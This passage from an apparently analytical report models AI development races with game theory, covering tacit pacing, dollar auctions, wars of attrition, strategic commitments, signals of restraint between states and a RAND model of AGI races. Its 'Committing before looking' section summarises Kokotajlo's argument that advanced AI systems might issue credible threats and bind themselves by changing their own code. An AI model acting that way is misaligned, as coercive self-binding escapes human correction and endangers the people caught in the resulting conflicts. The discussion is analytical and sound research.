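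The model also assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate, *g*. In practice, the companies do much of the safety research themselves. If one company's research raises the threshold for both, each would like the other to pay for it, so *g* could fall even if both keep to the pace.

The model also assumes a fixed top speed, although a company that paces may keep buying chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies this problem for two countries that have agreed to pause. Because computing power keeps growing, the time a follower would need to secretly reach the leader's frozen level falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold only until about month 19, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. Tacit pacing would face the same pressure. If a firm's top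 speed doubled while safety still advanced at 1/2, a cheater would gain three times as large a lead before its rival saw the cheating.

### A third racer

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results for two firms, and nobody has shown that they extend to more. In a larger group, racing to punish a defector also endangers the firms that kept to the slower pace. A firm would also have to decide whether to end the slowdown over one defector among several.

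Gan's model of racing labs gives some reason for pessimism, because each lab is less willing to delay when it has more rivals. With two labs, each will delay another month only if that cuts the hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. This threshold rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four. The share of computing power that each lab spends on capability research also rises, from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, the most the model allows.

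Rivals may not follow a lab that slows down a little. If all labs start from equal positions, rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives more reason for hope. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors in that model should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more caution.

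Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in Gan's model cannot threaten to resume racing if another lab breaks the pledge, so the conclusion does not settle whether three or more labs that watch each other could keep a slower pace.

Actual pauses have not settled whether AI companies would slow down in response to a rival's restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach in 2026 forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI made that pause in response to an accident, not because a rival had slowed down.

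Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but companies and states race at the same time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. In the model, a racer that is still behind adds no danger, so two leading companies could pace each other for a while without the third. But if the third caught up and kept racing, it would push the frontier past the threshold whatever the other two did.

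## How past spending draws rivals further in

The firms in the last two sections decide whether to continue by comparing future gains with future losses, and ignore what they have already spent. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a party game in which past spending seems to lead players to spend more.

### The dollar auction

An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay its bid and gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) follows the bids upwards. Suppose A is behind and can raise its bid to five cents above B's:

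| A's bid | B's bid | A stops | A raises and B then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | loses $0.20 | gains $0.70 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | loses $0.95 | loses $0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | loses $1.95 | loses $1.05 |

A faces the same choice in every row. Raising costs A another ten cents. If B then stops, A wins the dollar and ends up 90 cents better off than if A had stopped. This holds whether the bidding is at twenty cents or two dollars, and B reasons the same way when it is behind.

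Shubik found that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon in the dollar auction, at least at lively parties. The bidders see every bid and may be able to talk, but they have no binding agreement. If they agreed to stop at five cents and split the gain, either could still bid again.

### Ending the auction with the first bid

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, shows that rational bidders with known budgets would not escalate at all. Suppose both have $2.50, bids rise in steps of five cents, and nobody bids unless it leaves them strictly better off. The solution works backwards from the last possible bid:

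1. A bidder who reaches $2.50 wins, because the rival cannot go higher.
2. A bidder at $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and win the dollar. A rival at $1.50 or less would have to add at least a dollar, which is not worth it. So the first to reach $1.55 wins.
3. A bidder at 60 cents would likewise pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, and a rival at 55 cents or less would not. So the first to reach 60 cents wins.

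The first bidder therefore opens with 60 cents, the other does not bid, and the auction ends. O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, traps only people who bid irrationally.

However, the right opening bid depends on exactly how much money the bidders have. The same reasoning gives an opening bid of 95 cents if each has $2.85, but five cents if each has $2.90. A bidder that is slightly wrong about its rival's budget could therefore start the contest it meant to prevent. AI companies can also raise more money from their investors, so their rivals do not know how high the bidding can go.

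### Quitting at random

*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) removes the budget limit. In one equilibrium, two bidders keep overtaking each other, and whoever is behind has a 10% chance of quitting each time. Raising costs ten cents and brings a 10% chance of winning a dollar, so the bidder who is behind is indifferent between raising and quitting. The probability of quitting stays the same as the bids rise, because money already bid is lost either way.

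In this equilibrium, once the bids stand at five and ten cents, the winning bid exceeds a dollar in 14% of auctions, so some overbidding is compatible with rational play. But total payments reach three dollars in only 5% of those auctions, so Shubik's guests probably went further than the equilibrium predicts. Ødegaard and Zheng also prove that the auctioneer can't receive more than a dollar on average in any equilibrium, although Shubik had thought this possible.

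The game has many other equilibria. In one, the first player bids five cents and nobody outbids them, because everyone expects a higher bid to start a contest that isn't worth joining. Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that escalation may be a failure to coordinate on one equilibrium. With three bidders, there are also equilibria in which the bidder in last place keeps jumping to the front until it falls too far behind.

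The dollar auction is a type of *all-pay auction*, in which losers pay too. In the simplest type, two players each make one secret bid for a prize worth *V*. In equilibrium, each picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and *V*. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*/*V*, so its expected winnings equal the bid itself. Neither player bids more than *V*. Players bid more than the prize is worth only when they can see that they are behind and add to their bids.

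In a war of attrition, let the prize be worth *V* and staying in cost each player 1 per unit of time. If the rival quits at rate *h*, staying for a short time d*t* costs d*t* and wins the prize with probability *h* · d*t*. A player is indifferent between staying and quitting if

*h* · *V* = 1

so in the symmetric equilibrium each player quits at rate 1/*V*. With two players, the contest ends at rate 2/*V* and lasts *V*/2 on average. Each player pays *V*/2 on average and wins half the time, so the expected gain is zero.

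If two companies each spend $1 billion a month to win a prize worth $10 billion, the contest lasts five months on average. It lasts more than ten months in 14% of cases, and then even the winner loses money. Doubling the prize doubles the average length and still leaves each company with an expected gain of zero.

Counterintuitively, the player with the larger prize tends to quit sooner. A's quitting rate has to keep B indifferent between staying and quitting, so it depends on B's prize and not on A's. As in the game of chicken, there are also equilibria in which one player is sure to stay and the other quits at once.

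### When each side knows only its own stakes

Private information can remove this oddity. In the model from *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026), the side with less to gain concedes first, as long as both sides draw their stakes from the same distribution. Staying in brings a growing risk of disaster instead of a financial cost. If one side concedes before disaster strikes, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 + *θ*, where *θ* is the winner's benefit from prevailing. If disaster comes first, both get 0.

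When both sides have the same known *θ*, the earlier reasoning applies, with hazard in place of time. Each concedes at a rate of 1/*θ* per unit of hazard, so someone concedes before the disaster with probability

2 / (2 + *θ*)

Now suppose that each side privately knows its own benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A side with a benefit of 0.2 concedes once the accumulated risk reaches 2%, a side with 0.5 concedes at 18%, and a side with 0.9 concedes at 75%. Even waiting until 75% can be reasonable, because risk already survived, like money already bid, doesn't affect the choice. At each moment, a side weighs only the next bit of risk against the chance that its rival is about to concede.

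The table shows the chance that one side concedes before disaster, both when the sides know only the average benefit and when each knows its own benefit exactly.

| Range of possible benefits | Each knows only the average | Each knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

Better knowledge makes a side with little to gain concede earlier and a side with much to gain hold out longer. The first effect is stronger because a single concession ends the contest.

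Larger prizes have the opposite effect. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, raising the average benefit from 0.5 to 0.67 lowers the chance that one side concedes in time from 87% to 81%. Both sides are worse off on average, even though the winner gets more. Making each step of escalation less dangerous does not help either, because both sides then go further and the overall chance of disaster stays the same.

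For these results, Sorokin and Winter assume that one side's benefit reveals nothing about the other's, and they make no claim about cases where it does. That assumption is doubtful for AI companies, since much of what each could win depends on how valuable AI turns out to be for everyone. Sorokin and Winter also show that when the two sides start with unequal information, improving only one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely.

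### How people bid

Psychologists explain the dollar auction by *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In the classic experiment of the 1970s, people put the most money into a company's failing division when they had chosen that division themselves.

In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike checked that everyone understood the rules, then auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four. They also tried several ways of preparing people for the auction.

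| Players | Preparation | Groups that bid above 10 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Students | none | 6 of 7 |
| Executives | none | 4 of 7 |
| Students | an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 |
| Students | setting themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
| Students | seeing earlier groups' results | 1 of 7 |
| Students | one dollar auction | 1 of 7 |
| Executives | one dollar auction | 3 of 7 |

In the first group of students, even the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. Setting a limit did not help much, because 11 of the 28 students who set one went over it. One auction reached 111 francs. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the overbidding to people's inability to foresee how badly they will want to win once the bidding starts. Seven groups is a small sample, but people also overbid in a larger online version against a computer program.

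A more famous result is less reliable. In a class of about 70 executives, a professor named Murnighan sold a $20 bill at auction for $54 and then another for $2,000. Hafenbrädl and Woike point out that the bidders did not have to pay the full $2,000 and may have expected this.

In *The Dollar Auction Game*, Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016) had people bid for a euro alone or in teams of two. Teams bid less on average than individuals, but still far more than in the equilibrium where the first bidder offers the minimum and the other stays out. This is mildly encouraging, since companies and governments seldom leave such decisions to one person.

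Overbidding alone does not prove that past spending affects people's choices, because players who quit at random sometimes overbid too. A better test is whether bidders become less willing to quit as they spend more. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* looks for this pattern in 166,000 auctions on the website Swoopo, where bidders paid a nonrefundable fee for each bid. The site lost money on more than half of its auctions, but its total revenue was far above what the rational model predicts. This is consistent with bidders growing more attached as they spend, although bidders who simply like the game could also raise revenue.

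Language models deciding alone do not seem to show the sunk-cost effect. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of the classic investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had $20 million to split between two divisions. The model gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had chosen that division earlier, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. But when two copies decided together as equals, they escalated in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one was in charge. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in language models under any condition tested.

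### Is the AI race a dollar auction?

AI companies invite this comparison because they spend enormous sums and respond to each other's spending. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in a cycle where each company's investment pushes the others to invest more. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, as saying in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much.

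A company that invests because it fears losing its cloud business is reasoning about the future, and it would have the same reason to invest if it had spent nothing so far. Matched spending between companies isn't evidence of a dollar auction either, because it could occur in almost any of the races in this report. Evidence for the dollar auction would be a company that expected to lose money on the next billion but spent it anyway to avoid admitting that the earlier billions were wasted. Even then, outsiders would find it hard to rule out that the company had raised its estimate of the prize, since the value of the prize in an AI race isn't fixed.

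A losing bidder in the dollar auction is left with nothing, whereas a company that drops out of an AI race still owns data centres and chips, but it can't wait long to sell them. *The biggest bet in history* assumes that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, or 15% on a more generous estimate in line with resale prices for used chips. Half of the value is gone in about two and a half years at the higher rate and about four years at the lower one. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) contrasts this with the telecoms crash of 2001, when newcomers could buy long-lived equipment cheaply.

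Resale value does not necessarily make a war of attrition less wasteful. If companies can recover half of what they spend, staying in costs half as much, so each quits at half the rate. The contest then lasts twice as long, and their average net losses do not change.

A prize for second place makes more difference. If the loser gets *W*, the players compete only for *V* − *W*. Each quits at rate 1/(*V* − *W*) and can expect to gain *W* instead of nothing. In the earlier example, a second prize of $4 billion would shorten the average contest from five months to three. Cloud computing, a market that Sequoia Capital puts at $250 billion, supports several large companies, so second place in AI may pay well too. The dollar auction fits better if the first company to build very advanced AI would leave almost nothing for the others, as in some of the earlier models.

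The comparison also changes if the bids are risks instead of money. Two teams may keep dropping precautions to stay ahead of each other, but unlike a bidder, a team can take back its bid until it launches its system. Suppose A's system has a 99% chance of causing a disaster and B's has a 98% chance, and each team values a rival's success at half of its own. If A wins, its expected payoff is only 1% of the full prize. If A withdraws and B responds by cutting its risk to 1%, A's expected payoff is almost 50%. Each team would still rather see the other withdraw, so the game resembles chicken. A gains from withdrawing only if B learns about it, because if B keeps its risk at 98%, A's expected payoff is still 1%.

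## How commitments deter or provoke a rival

Money already spent should not affect a bidder's next move in the dollar auction. But spending can change what a player will want to do later, and a rival that sees this may change its own plans. A *commitment* is an act that removes or penalises some of a player's own later options. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Schelling's paradox that a player may gain power over its rival by being able to limit its own choices.

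### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. In the earlier example, two AI developers each get 40 if both hurry and 70 if both hold back. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and its rival gets 50. Without commitments, each hurries half the time and gets 60 on average.

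If A commits to hurrying and B sees this, B gets 50 by holding back or 40 by hurrying, so it holds back and A gets 80. If A commits in secret, B still hurries half the time, and A can expect 60, as before.

Suppose each rival has one chance to commit to hurrying, and both must decide at the same moment, without seeing the other's choice. If neither commits, they play the ordinary game and expect 60 each. If both commit, they get 40 each, so the option to commit can leave both worse off.

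| Commitment stage | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60, 60 | 50, 80 |
| A commits | 80, 50 | 40, 40 |

Choosing whether to commit is another game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both rivals randomise, each commits two thirds of the time. Both end up hurrying in 47% of cases, compared with 25% if neither could commit, and each has an expected payoff of only 53.

The effect of a visible commitment depends on the game. The next table shows the result when A commits and B then makes its best choice.

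| Game | A commits to hurry | A commits to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40, 40 | 10, 80 |
| Stag hunt | 55, 55 | 70, 70 |
| Chicken | 80, 50 | 50, 80 |

A commitment to speed makes the rival give way in chicken but provokes it in a stag hunt. A developer that mistakes a stag hunt for chicken and commits to speed earns 15 points less than the 70 it would have earned by committing to hold back.

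### Building capacity early

Economists worked out much of this theory by studying factories. Older theories assumed that an established firm would keep its output up if a rival entered its market. The Nobel Prize (2014) background paper on the economist Jean Tirole points out that this assumption had no real justification, because the firm might prefer to cut output once the rival had arrived. Building a factory is harder to reverse than making a sales plan. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that capacity keeps newcomers out partly because it is irreversible, even if some of it stands idle. In 1980 Avinash Dixit added a stricter test, under which a threatened response counts only if the firm would want to carry it out after a rival had entered.

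Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Capital as a Commitment*, studied two firms that build up capital over time without a binding agreement. Each firm sees the other's capital, can build only at a limited speed, and cannot undo what it has built.

A firm's capacity can change what its rival finds worth doing. In a simple example, each unit of capacity earns a profit of 12 minus the total number of units the two firms have built.

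| | A's units | B's units | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other build | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A builds first and B sees it | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both stop early | 5 | 2 | 25 | 10 |

In the second row, B builds less because A's units have made B's less profitable, so A does not have to threaten anything. But if B could not see A's factory and built 4 units as usual, A's 6 units would earn only 12, and A would do better to build 4. Ellison's lecture slides *Strategic Investment* (2022) use this case of an unseen investment as the baseline for judging whether a firm overinvests to influence its rival.

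The third row shows an example of what Fudenberg and Tirole added. A has a head start and has built 5 units by the time B has built 2. If A stayed at 5, B would grow to 3.5 units and earn about 12. But if B starts to grow, A does better by racing to 6 units, which leaves B with about 3 units and a profit of 9. B therefore stays at 2. A has no reason to grow either, because 5 units is its best size against a rival with 2.

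Fudenberg (2015), in *Tirole’s Industrial Regulation and Organization Legacy in Economics*, recalls that his 1983 paper with Tirole began as an attempt to correct a mistake in an earlier model by Spence, in which the leader always builds as fast as it can up to some level. Fudenberg and Tirole found a range of equilibria in which both firms stop sooner and earn more, because the leader would resume building if the follower "steps over the line". The firms restrain themselves without an agreement, as in the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh. But many lines would work, and the model does not determine which one the firms will settle on.

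A firm can sometimes keep its rival out of the market. Suppose B must pay 4 to enter. If A builds 8 units, B cannot earn more than the entry cost, so it stays out and A earns 32. If entry costs only 0.5, A would have to build between 10 and 11 units to keep B out and would earn only 15, so it does better to let B in and earn 18.

### When a rival gives way and when it matches

Two actions are *strategic substitutes* if more of one makes the rival want to do less of the other, and *strategic complements* if it makes the rival want to do more. Capacity in the example is a substitute, so B builds less. Prices are usually complements. A firm that invests in cheaper production will charge less, its rival will cut prices too, and both may earn less than before. If the rival will stay in the market either way, the firm may do better not to invest.

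Fudenberg and Tirole gave names to the possible strategies in 1984. An investment makes a firm *tougher* if it lowers the rival's profit and *softer* if it raises it. Ellison's slides set out the best policy towards a rival that is staying:

| | Investment makes the firm tougher | Investment makes the firm softer |
|---|---|---|
| Rival gives way to toughness | invest more ("top dog") | invest less ("lean and hungry") |
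| Rival matches toughness | invest less ("puppy dog") | invest more ("fat cat") |

A firm that wants to keep a rival out of the market always wants to look tough. But the leading AI developers already compete with each other, so whether looking tough helps one of them depends on whether its rival would slow down or speed up in response.

The earlier models disagree about whether a commitment deters or provokes a rival. In Richardson's equations, each nation matches the other's arms. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, both teams become more careful if an investment widens the leader's lead and less careful if it helps the laggard catch up. Buying chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which team buys them.

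Moving first is not always an advantage. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Ramey studies firms that can avoid their fixed costs by leaving the market. A newcomer can then build so much capacity that the established firm leaves. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less at the start, the opposite of Spence's advice.

A commitment also matters only while it lasts. Maskin and Tirole point out that reacting to a firm's move is useless if the firm will have moved again by the time the reaction takes effect. In one of their models, described in the Nobel Prize paper, a market has room for only one firm and each choice of output binds for two periods. To keep its rival out, the firm in the market must produce more than a secure monopolist would. If both firms are very patient, it must produce almost as much as a competitive industry, so the monopoly is worth little.

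Buying AI hardware is a fairly weak commitment to racing. The hardware loses value quickly, so its owner has to keep renewing the commitment. The owner can also rent the chips out or use them for safety research, so buying them commits a company to having computing power but not to using it to move faster.

### Committing before looking

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could rush into commitments that end in disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would lead to a worse outcome, and makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in without retaliating. An agent that commits early can therefore control one that commits later.

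"Early" here means before learning what the other side has done, even if the other side moved first. In chicken, B can still commit to hurrying if it has not seen A's move. Once B sees that A has committed, its best choice is to hold back. B may therefore prefer not to look, because A gains nothing by committing if it knows that B won't look. Observation helped firms keep a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here it makes the observer easier to exploit.

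Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but define fairness slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

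Suppose two rivals, A and B, have 100 units to divide, but B can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33, because it divides the units in proportion to the most each side could get, and A's maximum is twice B's. If A has committed to taking 67 and B to taking 50, their claims total 117 units, and neither can back down even though each regards the other as a bully.

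One objection is that agents clever enough to bind themselves would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early may make them commit before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that people rarely end up in such fights. Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself by changing its own code, and that some AI systems might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These replies make the problem look less serious for today's companies and governments, whose leaders can usually reverse a decision and have to deal with the same rivals again. Kokotajlo is not certain that it is a big problem even for AI systems.

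*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a reply to this argument, disputes the time pressure. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before examining its rival's commitment. It can also make its punishments proportionate. Suppose two sides each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra punishment deters a side from demanding 70% in the hope that its rival will give in. Without it, the worst that side could expect would be 49%.

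This rule works well only if the demands nearly fit together. If both sides demand *d* per cent, where *d* is above 50, each ends up with

200 − 3 · *d*

per cent of the pie. Demands of 55% leave each with 35%, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing. In the earlier dispute about fairness, A would get 33 units and B 17, so half of the total would be lost. That is still better than a fight that destroys everything.

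The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in its argument about time pressure. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any rival that had committed without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception cannot have encouraged such a rival to commit. But if agents reason this way, committing early and blindly becomes advantageous again. A commenter suggested that agents should refuse unfair demands even from a rival that can no longer change its mind, because a general habit of refusal would discourage others from committing. That works only if the others can predict the refusal before they commit.

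Another remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments bind. Each side registers its commitment publicly and can withdraw it during a fixed period. Only the side that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's, for example by withdrawing if the earlier commitment stands. In chicken, the later side then gives way and there is no crash. If each developer is equally likely to register first, each has an expected payoff of 65, compared with 53 when they commit simultaneously and 60 without commitments.

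The delay does not remove the advantage of registering first. It also requires that both sides trust the register and that neither can bind itself faster elsewhere. Rivals that could set up such a system would already have much of the communication channel whose absence caused the problem.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

A commitment can also be meant to reassure a rival. If one state seems about to gain a *decisive strategic advantage* through AI, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, a frightened rival might attack before that happens. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

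In a 1997 model by Fearon, a state tries to show that it would fight if challenged. In one adaptation of this model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and State B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the advantage and either uses it against B or holds back.

Suppose that an attack by B would give each side a payoff of -10. If A uses its advantage, B gets -50, while A gets 100 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained. If A holds back, both get 0. B then attacks if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that A will use the advantage.

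A *costly signal* is informative because a player of another type would not find it worth the price. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

| Signal | When A bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, only if it uses the advantage | a public promise |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | upkeep of a foreign base |
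| Reducible cost | now, but it recovers the cost if it holds back | assets held by a third party |

**Sunk and instalment costs** fail to signal restraint. A restrained state would give up at most 10 to avoid being attacked, because that is all it would lose in an attack. An aggressive state would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the attack also lets it win 100 later. An aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from it. In Fearon's original setting, sunk costs can be informative because they can reveal that a state cares enough to fight, but here the aggressive state gains more from being believed.

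In the basic model, **tying hands** does not separate the two types either, but it can still prevent war. If breaking the promise lowers A's payoff by at least 100, even an aggressive state gains nothing by using its advantage. Both types make the promise and keep it, so B can wait without knowing which type it faces. If the loss is smaller, an aggressive state makes the promise, waits, and then breaks it.

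**Reducible costs** work the same way. If A deposits assets worth at least 100 that it would lose by using the advantage, both types hold back.

Tying hands and reducible costs can separate the types only if an aggressive state would also lose something by leaving its advantage unused, for example because a rival would catch up. Suppose that loss is 20. If the penalty for using the advantage after making the promise is 110 or more, an aggressive state does at least as well by making no promise and being attacked, which loses it only 10. B can then infer A's type from whether A makes the promise. But B attacks if A makes no promise, so there is still a war whenever A is aggressive. Binding both types is therefore more useful for preventing war than telling them apart.

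A state's promises about how it will act once dominant are hard to make binding in practice, because a penalty that looks large today may look small to it then. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the state. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals because they don't rely on reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit might have to be too large for politicians to accept, and a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

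A state's intentions can also change, for example after an election. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained state may turn aggressive, B waits only if the probability of that change is no more than the cost of an attack divided by the harm B fears. In the example, this limit is 10/50, or 20%. The calculation assumes that the newly aggressive state would use its advantage. A penalty of more than 100 would still deter it from doing so, which is another reason to prefer binding signals.

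A more ambitious option is to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. B would have to be sure that the systems it knows about would refuse, that A has no secret ones, and that A's systems would not help build successors without the restriction. Nobody can yet verify all of this, so a foreclosure guarantee does not avoid the problem of observation.

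Smaller measures might be enough, because a real rival would be unsure about several things. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would get it, and a 70% chance that A would then abuse it. The overall risk is 21%, just above the level at which B attacks. Lowering the last figure to 65% would prevent the attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures that would be inadequate alone, including regular diplomacy. However, their formal model does not show how much any of these would change a rival's beliefs.

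### "We hold back if you do"

In a prisoner's dilemma, if A commits unconditionally to holding back, B hurries and A gets only 10. A can do better with a conditional commitment. Suppose A binds itself to hold back if B does and to hurry if B hurries, and B knows this. B then gets 70 by holding back or 40 by hurrying, so it holds back.

A can make its action depend on B's move only if it sees that move first. If the two move at the same time, each can instead make its action depend on the other's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which both sides do this, which can make mutual cooperation a stable equilibrium. But A's commitment then refers to B's, which refers to A's, and so on without end. Each side also has to reveal its commitment, or even its source code if it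 is a program, and the two commitments may be incompatible. For example, if each developer promises to slow down once the other has started to slow down, neither ever starts.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the endless loop by dividing the process into stages. Each agent proposes its own action, sees what the others have proposed, and then accepts or rejects the whole plan, which is binding only if everyone accepts. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents can propose to hold back and then accept the plan, with no risk that only one of them holds back. But this requires a way to exchange proposals and something to enforce the result, and rivals without a channel have neither.

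Without communication, B has to infer the condition on A's commitment from A's behaviour. While B is hurrying, B cannot tell whether A would hold back if B did, because A hurries in either case. B can find out only by slowing down and watching how A responds.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B loses 30 points by holding back alone for one round. If A responds by holding back too, B gains 30 points in every later round that the slowdown lasts. Testing whether A will respond is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of a response is above 10% for a ten-round slowdown, or above 50% for a two-round one. B loses more if A responds slowly, because B falls further behind while it waits.

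A also has to recognise the test, but it might mistake a small slowdown by B for a technical problem and an unannounced pause for secrecy. The condition therefore has to be one that, like Schelling's tacit limits, both sides can see and would interpret the same way, such as whether a company has released a stronger model.

Company leaders have expressed a conditional preference for a pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither statement is a conditional commitment, because neither company would face a penalty for continuing to race after its rivals had stopped. The statements also leave open what would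 count as a pause and how anyone would know it had begun.

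## Why states might rush, wait or sabotage

If the winner of an AI race gains a decisive strategic advantage, a government that comes second may lose its independence. A government can speed up to prevent this, wait in the hope that both sides will be careful, or attack the rival's project, which few companies would dare to do.

### Which beliefs produce which game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They use it to work out what two governments should do given their beliefs about how valuable or dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be, without taking a position on that question themselves.

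Each country chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If at least one accelerates, each country has an expected loss of *c* from the added danger.

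Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace therefore costs *c* and brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − *x*) · (*A* − *B*)

If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, so that the gain is 20. Each country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − *c* |
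| Accelerate | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is, as in the earlier case where one hasty developer created the whole danger. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 20/*c*. A greater danger only lowers this threshold, from 80% when *c* is 25 to 20% when *c* is 100.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the countries earn nothing from AI before then, and each responds to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. A country that breaks a mutual slowdown gains a speed advantage for only one round. The slowdown can hold if the cost *c* is more than 20 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round, which means above 2 for a 10% chance and above 10 for a 50% chance. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach, so slower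 detection and faster progress both make restraint harder by raising the chance that AGI arrives within a round.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone protects nobody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the danger depend on how careful the winner is. A state that pauses may still win, and its victory is then safe, so pausing can be worthwhile even against a rival that races. The model uses five numbers:

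- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the harm that each state expects from losing control of the technology, on the same scale.
- *s* is the chance that a racing state's victory is safe, which the paper sets at 0.85. A pausing state's victory is always safe.
- *σ* measures how much luck affects the result. It is the inverse of the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

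Let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and let *b* be (1 − *s*) / *σ*. A state prefers to pause in response to a pause if

*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) · (1 − exp(−*b*)) · *q* − 1

and it prefers to pause in response to racing if

*C* ≥ *s* · *W* / (1 − *s*) · (exp(*b*) − 1) · *q* − 1

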